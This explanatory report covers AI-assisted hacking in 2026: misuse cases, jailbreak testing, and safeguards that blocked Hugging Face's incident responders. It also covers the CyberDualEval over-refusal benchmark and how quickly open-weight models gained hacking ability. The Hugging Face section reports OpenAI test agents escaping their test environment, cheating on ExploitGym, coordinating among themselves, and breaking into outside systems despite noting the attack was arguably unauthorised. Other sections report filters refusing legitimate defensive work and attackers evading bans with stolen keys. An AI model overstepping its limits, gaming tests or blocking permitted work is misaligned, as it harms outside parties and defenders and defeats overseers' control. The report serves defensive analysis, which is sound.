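A French-speaking activist who targeted political parties, media and think-tanks is a better example of what one person can now do. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine to look up individuals in the stolen data. Anthropic argues that campaigns like this would have needed a team a year earlier. The amount of programming involved makes that believable, though nobody can observe how the same person would have done without Claude.

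The report distinguishes a model's autonomy from the damage it does. In several of the most serious intrusions, a person directed every step. People also kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. None of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. The attackers got in mostly through stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing.

### No known attacks with Fable or Mythos

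All but one of Anthropic's misuse cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The exception was a case of distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's answers. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. At first sight, this strongly supports restricting the most capable models.

The result for Mythos is encouraging but not surprising, because its users were at most a few hundred organisations that Anthropic had vetted and monitored. A more interesting case is a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and stole customers' access keys from one AI vendor, but never reached the model. That is a success against a determined attacker, though it doesn't rule out a more careful one whom Anthropic failed to notice.

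Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, so the public had less than twelve weeks with it before the end of August, even ignoring the suspension of access that Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reported four days after the launch. Investigations take time, so Anthropic might not yet have found attacks from August when it wrote the report. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the general release of Fable 5.1 on September 1, too late for the report to cover it.

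Fable's safeguards also affect how misuse appears in the records. When Fable's classifiers flagged a hacking request, Opus 4.8 answered it, so an attacker who chose Fable could have ended up using Opus. This is how the safeguard should work, but if the records contain no Fable cases, attackers may still have wanted to use it.

An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, in more than 1,000 hours of testing, which suggests the safeguards were hard to beat. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic doubts it can prevent all such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use them widely.

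The spying, the thefts and the activist's campaign all relied on less capable Claude models that anyone could pay to use. Anthropic's restrictions may well have prevented worse harm, but a list of cases that happened can't show how much.

### What OpenAI and Google saw

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published a month before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, gave a less dramatic view. It found that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. The company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, a total that includes scams and propaganda as well as hacking.

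The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. GTG-1002 relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, but it stood out for how much of the work the model did with them. OpenAI's description was accurate about the methods but, at least as a description of the whole field, gave little idea of how much speed could matter.

Google can study attacks both as the provider of the Gemini models and as the owner of Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives more detail on the criminals' zero-day that Google disclosed in May. Google has high confidence that a model helped to find and exploit the flaw, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It doesn't believe the model was Gemini. So even perfect monitoring of Gemini would have missed this case, and Google learned of it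 only because it also studies attackers' tools.

Attackers often use several companies' models, so each provider sees only part of their activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) makes this point about a Chinese influence operation. Sharing intelligence helps providers combine what they see, but each can share only the activity it has noticed.

### Detected users and reported cases

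The percentages in a study of banned accounts depend on which attackers the provider catches. Suppose 900 attackers want help with malware and 100 want help inside a network. If the provider catches 40% of the first group and 20% of the second, it will ban 360 and 20. The second group then makes up about 5% of the banned accounts but 10% of the attackers. The figure of 6.5% in Anthropic's study could be too low for this reason, or too high if activity inside networks is easier to spot.

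Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. They show what some attackers can do, but they can't be used to estimate how many attackers do it.

A company that reports on itself has mixed motives. An attack that used its model is embarrassing, but describing how it caught the attackers is good publicity. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign also recommended using AI for defence, and Anthropic sells AI. The absence of Fable and Mythos cases is particularly convenient for the company because it supports both its safety policy and its decision to sell Fable to the public.

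Outside evidence makes some cases much more credible. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. In at least one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Microsoft separately described a method that the Russian-speaking spy in Anthropic's September report used to infect hotel guests' devices. Independent investigators could corroborate more cases if providers gave them access to the underlying records, but these also contain victims' data and other people's conversations.

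### People who come back

Someone whose account is banned can open another. Google found a group linked to China trying out a program that automatically registered and cancelled paid accounts. Another group combined accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so losing one would hardly interrupt its work. OpenAI's October 2025 report described a likely Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban.

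Some attackers steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, instead of opening their own accounts. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The provider bills the attacker's usage to the customer whose key was stolen, and the activity appears under that customer's name. The provider can cancel the key, but this may interrupt the customer's own service, and the attacker may have more keys.

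Banned attackers still lose time and perhaps access in the middle of an operation, and each investigation gives the provider a better idea of what to look for. Judging how much bans achieve would require knowing what share of banned attackers return and how long they stay away. Providers would struggle to measure this because they don't recognise the attackers who return most successfully.

A ban can also come too late. The September report describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. According to The Next Web, the finished system ran on locally installed models, so Anthropic's ban on the account did not affect it.

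## The Hugging Face intrusion: safeguards that blocked the investigators

The filters that stop attackers can also stop people investigating an attack, because both groups send the model the same kind of material. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, ran into this problem in July 2026. An AI agent system had broken into its network, and when its security team turned to commercial models for help, the models' filters blocked much of the work.

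### Four and a half days in July

The intrusion began early on Thursday, July 9, and ended on the afternoon of Monday, July 13. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise in its security records, and a combination of these warnings revealed the break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

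The agents got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, then collected credentials and moved through several groups of internal computers. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It later published a timeline of about 17,600 actions, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) summarizes. By then the company had established that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with tests of hacking ability.

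Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or software packages. Tampering could have done much more harm than the theft, because so many people download and run what the company hosts. SANS, the security training institute, reports that Hugging Face still rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its team could not distinguish code the agents had left behind from real malware.

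### Analysing 17,000 events

To repair the damage, the team had to find out what the attacking agents had done. Reviewing the 17,000 recorded events at one minute each would take a person about 283 hours, or seven working weeks. Hugging Face gave the job to other AI agents, which reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched, extracted indicators of compromise and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Speed matters because an attacker can keep using a stolen credential until someone cancels it.

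The team first tried models from commercial providers, which meant sending them many real attack commands and pieces of exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work".

Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The model deciphered most of the material the intruder had encrypted. Running it locally also meant the team did not have to send the attack records, which referred to stolen credentials, to another company.

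The disclosure gives no figure for the time lost to blocked requests. Hugging Face probably didn't lose much, because it had another model and the computers to run it. A hospital in the same position might not have had another model or the computers to run one.

### The attacker was a capability test

Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind the attack. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported on July 20 that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thought the team had stopped the agents before the people in charge of them got involved. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. Nobody had ordered the attack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, as is usual in such tests. The models left the test environment and reached outside systems, including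 Hugging Face's.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents went to Hugging Face to look for solutions to tasks in ExploitGym, the test they were taking. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed during the incident were among those 198. Most agents already had the correct answer through cheating, but some had read that the grading program also checked how a model had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

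Most of the agents' actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's timeline, noted that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. A ransomware gang would not have been so careful. The damage was still considerable. In its technical report, OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

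A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, then carried on, while others declined to join in.

OpenAI was slow to realise any of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff on June 27 to suspicious activity by agents in an earlier run of the test, and the staff on call decided the run could continue. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after its disclosure, but only as a worried customer. It connected the intrusion to its agents on July 20, when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response.

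That summer, Anthropic (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026), OpenAI (2026) and AISI reported further tests in which models had acted against real people or organisations.

### When a test harms outsiders

A capability test can therefore harm people who have nothing to do with it. With the safeguards off, those people depend on the test being isolated and monitored. They may not find out that they have been harmed. Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed, and learned of it only because Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement.

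Developers still need such tests, but a test on a simulated network can do real harm if the model can get out or someone accidentally leaves a connection open. Testers used to treat these networks as harmless because nothing in them was real.

Hugging Face had to rebuild a third of its infrastructure after the intrusion. Schneier on Security asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. But a prosecutor would probably struggle to prove intent, because no one at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face.

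OpenAI took the research model out of use, locked away its weights and disabled ExploitGym. It also paused some training and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Its longer-term changes cover four areas:

- **Isolation:** OpenAI is separating risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems, and is using its own models to keep testing the barriers.
- **Monitoring:** It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests.
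- **Response:** After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.
- **Training:** OpenAI is teaching models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

The 30-minute rule addresses the June failure most directly, because staff had seen a warning and let the test continue. Monitoring might also have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in this test. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

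### Why a filter can't recognise a responder

Suppose two people paste the same malicious code into a chatbot and ask what it does. One found it on a company server and wants to remove it, while the other bought it from a criminal and wants to know whether it will work. Their requests can be identical word for word, and so can the best answers. The two people differ in who they are and what they will do next, which the text of their requests doesn't show.

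The responder could explain the situation, but an attacker can make up a similar story, as the Aur0ra operators did. A filter will let liars through if it accepts such explanations and block honest people if it doesn't. A better classifier can reduce both mistakes when attackers and responders word their requests differently, but not when their requests are identical.

Even an accurate filter will block many more legitimate requests than malicious ones if attackers are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 security requests, 1,000 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones.

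| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 |
| Answered | 50 | 989,010 |

Of the 10,940 blocked requests, 950 are malicious, or about 8.7%. The filter blocks more than ten defenders' requests for every attacker's request it stops. For half of its blocks to be correct, its error rate on legitimate requests would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%.

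Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time the mistakes waste and how much harm the blocks prevent. If each wrongly blocked request wastes ten minutes, defenders lose 1,665 hours in total, or about an hour and three-quarters for each malicious request stopped. That is well worth it if the request would have led to a ransomware attack, but not if the attacker gets the same help a minute later from a downloaded model.

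The result also depends heavily on who sends the requests. If one in ten were malicious, the same filter would correctly block 95,000 requests and wrongly block 9,000, so about 91% of its blocks would be correct. A provider can therefore do much better by filtering suspicious accounts strictly and vetted ones lightly than by applying one rule to everyone.

A filter with an average error rate of 1% can have a much higher rate for some users. It makes most of its mistakes on legitimate work that closely resembles an attack, so it may never block a programmer fixing a web form but may block most requests from someone analysing a live intrusion. Tighter filters also disrupt routine work. Luta Security, a security firm, quotes Anthropic's admission that stricter safeguards on Fable 5 came "at the cost of flagging benign requests more often" during ordinary coding and debugging. The Batch's *Opus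 Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a team that switched models after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to do a security review of the team's own open-source project.

### CyberDualEval: measuring both kinds of mistake

Those are individual complaints, and people who get the help they want rarely write about it. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, a test published in November, measured the problem across ten models. They took 430 tasks built on existing vulnerabilities and practice challenges, and asked each model for three things in separate sessions:

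1. **Analysis:** find a flaw in the program's source code and explain it.
2. **Proof of concept:** build a minimal demonstration that the described flaw is real.
3. **Exploit:** use the flaw to achieve an attacker's goal, such as reading private information.

This makes 1,290 requests per model. Saebo and colleagues counted every analysis request as safe and every exploit request as risky. Proofs of concept are harder to classify, because one might only crash a program while another is almost a finished attack. Three security experts therefore scored each on a four-level scale, based on how much work an attacker who had it would still need to do. In the main results, the lower two levels count as safe and the upper two as risky, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

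To check the scale, the team gave two models working proofs of concept and asked them to build exploits. At the top level, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 when it started from nothing. At the lowest level, neither model succeeded. The scale evidently measures something real, but the experts often disagreed about individual cases. In about 18% of comparisons between two experts, one put a request on the safe side of the line and the other on the risky side, so no filter could match all of their judgments.

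The models treated proofs of concept very differently. In the table, success means that an automatic check confirmed a working result. It is measured only on the subset of risky requests for which the team had built such a check.

| Model | Safe proofs of concept refused | Risky proofs of concept refused | Success on risky requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0% |
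| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% | 41.4% |
| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Almost none | Almost none | 59.3% to 63.6% |

The five models in the first row refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of safe ones. Opus 4.8 refused safe proofs of concept more often than risky ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused the risky ones more often, but it still helped with most of them. The three open-weight models refused at most ten of 1,290 requests.

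Saebo and colleagues also combined the two kinds of mistake into one score, which adds the share of safe requests accepted to the share of risky requests refused and subtracts 1. A perfect model scores 1. A crude rule that accepts every analysis request and refuses everything else would score

430/587 + 703/703 − 1 ≈ 0.733

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. It did almost exactly what the crude rule does, except that it also refused five analysis requests. So even the best result gives no evidence that a model or its filter could tell a harmless demonstration from a dangerous one.

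Of the 5,614 closed-weight refusals, 5,586 came from the providers' filters or from a switch to another model, rather than from the model itself declining. This matches Hugging Face's experience. It also means a provider could change the outcome for a vetted customer without retraining the model.

Opus 5.5 shows how much ability a filter can keep from defenders. It accepted the smallest share of safe requests, 37.6%, but succeeded on 78.1% of the accepted requests that the team could check, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8. The test somewhat exaggerates the loss to an ordinary user, because it counted a request as refused whenever Opus 5.5's filter handed it to an older model, which might still have given a real customer a useful answer.

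The newer filters also triggered much sooner. Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before a refusal, while 863 of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals were immediate. Early refusal wastes less of a defender's time. It is also safer, because in 12 cases Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced a working proof of concept or exploit before the refusal.

### What happens when users explain themselves

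Saebo and colleagues repeated 50 tasks on five of the models, adding a short explanation at the start. In it, the user claimed to be a student, a member of the software's own security team, a penetration tester with permission or a researcher running a benchmark. People often ask such questions for these reasons, but a model cannot check whether the claims are true.

GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed little. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the share of safe requests it accepted fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the explanation. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%.

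Neither reaction helps defenders much. Opus 5.5 gave them less help when they explained themselves honestly, and the explanation that worked with GPT-5.6 Terra would have worked equally well for someone who was lying. A provider that wants its model to take a user's context into account has to verify that context outside the conversation.

These figures come from one run per request, and the experiment with explanations used only 50 tasks, so small differences between models mean little, but the contrast between open-weight and closed-weight models is far too large to be due to chance. The test also includes no incident response tasks. Its analysis tasks begin with a program's source code, whereas Hugging Face had to submit records full of live attack material, which a filter might be more likely to block.

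### Fewer safeguards or better access

Some people concluded from the Hugging Face case that safeguards hinder defenders rather than attackers. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble, according to Forlini. Delangue argued that attackers ignore guardrails anyway and that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the same capabilities. He has an interest in that conclusion because his company's business depends on open models, but the refusals did happen, and CyberDualEval independently found the same pattern.

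Their argument is strongest where a freely available model can already do the job, because blocking a request delays the defender but barely hinders the attacker. The argument is weaker for abilities that only the best closed-weight models have, because lifting the filters for everyone would also give those abilities to criminals who use commercial models.

The cause of the intrusion is also a reason not to simply remove safeguards. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running without their usual protections. When OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Those measures differ from the filters that blocked Hugging Face's team, so one can consistently want more of those measures and fewer mistakes from the filters.

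Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson than Sacks did. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its complaint on to the providers. It advised defenders to have a capable model that they can run themselves chosen and checked before an incident. SANS gives the same advice, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material. Hugging Face's reading fits the evidence better than Sacks's because it explains why the filters failed without supposing that they are useless against attackers.

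Verified access is the other option, but defenders have to arrange it in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the intrusion. Even for its lowest tier, Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, which is nearly half of the four and a half days that the agents spent attacking Hugging Face.

A company that runs its own model needs nobody's approval and doesn't have to share its stolen credentials with a model provider. It needs suitable computers and someone who has already tried the model on realistic attack records. Hugging Face had both because hosting models is its business. Smaller organisations will probably have to rely on an outside response firm and should ask, before signing a contract, which model the firm uses and whether that model will accept malicious code. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 only because Z.ai had published its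 weights, which attackers can also download.

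## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: capable models that anyone can download

GLM-5.2, the model that analysed the attack on Hugging Face, comes from Z.ai, a Beijing company that released the model and its weights on June 16, 2026. A month later another Chinese developer, Moonshot, announced a much larger model, Kimi K3, and then published its weights too. Government testers gave both models tests they had already given to the best American models, which makes it possible to measure preparation time.

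### What a developer gives up, and what users gain

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still filter and monitor its own service, but it can't control or recall the copies that people run elsewhere. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that this makes the checks before release unusually important. A licence does little to prevent criminal use. Moonshot attached commercial conditions to K3's weights, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, but a ransomware gang has no reason to respect them.

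Running such a model still takes powerful hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, so an attacker would have to rent several specialised servers or use a hosting company that offers the model. A hosting company can monitor and ban customers, but a banned customer can switch to another company.

Openness also has large benefits. AISI notes that users can keep their data on their own computers, adapt the model to a particular task and pay only for computing power. Nobody can change or withdraw the model once users depend on it. Anthropic's customers lacked this protection when the US government ordered the company to suspend Fable 5. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires the weights.

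### How far behind the open-weight models were

In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed-weight models. It tested the models on 70 narrow tasks and on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. For each open-weight model, it looked for a closed-weight model with about the same result and counted the months between their releases.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed-weight model | Gap |
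|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months. It had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it came out.

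The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on narrow tasks that both always solved. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so actual costs could differ.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't tune its software for them. It also trusts its results on networks less than its results on narrow tasks, because it has fewer network ranges. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

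CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February. It was still far behind the best, earning 21.4% of the available achievements on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

CAISI sent 30 openly malicious requests to GLM-5.2, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. CAISI then gave it ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose, and it never refused. An attacker who doesn't state a malicious purpose would therefore have little need to remove the model's refusals.

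### Kimi K3 in the same tests

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot published the weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
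| Flaws exploited to run the model's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests.

K3's average of 17 steps out of 32 overstates how much of the job it did. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. But the complete run shows that no step on this network was beyond K3. Its average was just above the 16 steps that Opus 4.6 had managed five months earlier, which fits AISI's estimate of the lag.

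Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar result from a separate test. K3 could solve multi-stage challenges in a suite where GLM-5.2 had solved none, largely because K3 kept track of an attack and recovered from setbacks better. On Irregular's harder set, FrontierCyber, K3 made progress but had no confirmed successes.

K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking tests. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it on answers from Claude, as a US government adviser has alleged. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. If this is right, filters on closed-weight models also slow the progress in hacking of open-weight models trained on their answers. But the explanation rests on an allegation, and Chinese developers still raised their models' hacking ability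 quickly over the next few months.

### What cheap repetition adds

A model that succeeds once in ten runs may sound unreliable, but an attacker may need only one success. If each run has a 10% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This gives 41% for five runs, 65% for ten and about 90% for 22. AISI and CAISI did not publish K3's cost per run. Twenty-two runs would cost $1,012 at GLM-5.2's $46 per run, or $1,870 at the $85 per run that AISI paid for Opus. K3 is a very large model and might cost more, but even several times these amounts would be small compared with a typical ransom.

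The 10% success rate is very uncertain because it comes from one success in ten runs. Its 95% Wilson interval is about 2% to 40%. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, an attacker would need about 130 runs at the low end of that range and five at the high end.

Independence is a much bigger problem. Each test run starts on a fresh copy of the network, whereas a failed attempt on a real company can alert its staff and cost the attacker the way in. Suppose each failed run has a 30% chance of ending the attack for good. The total chance of success, however many runs the attacker can afford, is then only

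0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 27%

Runs against the same company also tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose half of all companies have no weakness that the model can use, and each run against the other half has a 20% chance of success. The average chance is still 10%, but 22 runs against a random company would produce a breach only about half the time. They would almost certainly breach a company that has a usable weakness, but only half of companies have one.

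An attacker who doesn't care which company gets hit can avoid most of this by attacking 22 companies once each. An alarm at one usually doesn't warn the others, so the chance of at least one success goes back to about 90%, with 2.2 successes expected. Repeated attempts therefore help a ransomware gang more than a spy who wants one particular ministry's files. They also help anyone who builds exploits, because they can practise unobserved on their own copy of a program. K3's weakness at building exploits was probably the best news in the July tests.

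### When the preparation time ran out

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model with similar abilities should have appeared between August and November 2026. With the older lag of 6 to 10 months, it would have appeared between October 2026 and February 2027.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that it uses the same base as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model to carry out tasks. The card also states that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and more than doubled on tests of exploitation. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that this ability more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

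Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's argument for releasing the model to defenders. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to do safety work, so the public got them around the end of August, less than five months after the Mythos announcement.

Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. Chance could easily explain that difference.

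Anthropic sells a rival product and has an interest in describing a free one as dangerous. But Z.ai's own results support that description. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to CAISI's figure of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, though the two tests may have used different set-ups.

The evidence that GLM-5.3 can carry out whole attacks is weaker. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it trailed the leading closed models, which had also improved since April. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that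 GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in an exploitation test, while Claude Mythos 5 completed 247.

Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4. AISI has found that it performs about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released about five months earlier, in June. Since Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model had very probably matched Mythos Preview in all areas by November 4, just under seven months after Mythos Preview was announced in April. So the estimate of August to November was right, and the ability to build exploits arrived near the early end of that range.

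Many maintainers evidently needed more than five to seven months to prepare. On November 2, Anthropic's dashboard still listed 4,458 reported flaws in open-source software with no known patch. Attackers don't have Anthropic's list, but they can now search the same code with a model about as good as the one that produced the list.

AISI had warned in July that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. They did repeat it, after about the usual lag, but that doesn't guarantee they will do the same with the next jump. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and it later solved AISI's hardest range, which Mythos 5 had not solved. If the usual lag of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027.

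The lag could well shrink. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploitation results in two months without training a new base model. The lag could also grow, for instance if the developers of the strongest open-weight models stop publishing them. The measured lag also depends partly on when closed developers announce their models. If a company keeps a model secret for three extra months, the measured lag falls by three months even though its rivals are no faster. Defenders also lose three months of preparation, because they can't use a model they don't know about.

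### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The company also trained a version on the uncut data to measure how the removal affected the model's performance on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

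| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about 17% of the improvement:

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17

The other 83% remained, presumably because it came from general training in programming and in working through long tasks. Anthropic had explained Mythos Preview's abilities in the same way, and the same effect had surprised Z.ai. Removing much more of the skill would probably make the model worse at programming, which is what most customers pay for.

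The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter to someone who gets only one try. If two tries were independent, the released model would succeed at least once 96% of the time (1 − 0.19²), compared with 90.5% for the unfiltered version with one try. But two tries at the same flaw aren't really independent, and the filtering may have left the model unable to succeed on some flaws at all. If those are the most dangerous flaws, the filtering achieved more than the average suggests, but Moonshot's totals don't show whether they are.

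Filtering should last longer than a trained refusal if the model never learned the skill. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as K3's base with new post-training. If so, the filtering affected only the later training, and the model still has whatever K3's base learned about attacks.

Whether an attacker could restore the rest depends on their skill and resources. Zhang proposes that developers describe possible attackers before testing a model, by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. A ransomware affiliate probably lacks the money and equipment to retrain a model of this size, whereas a state has both. But one capable group could retrain the model and publish the result, and then everyone else, including the affiliate, would only have to download it.

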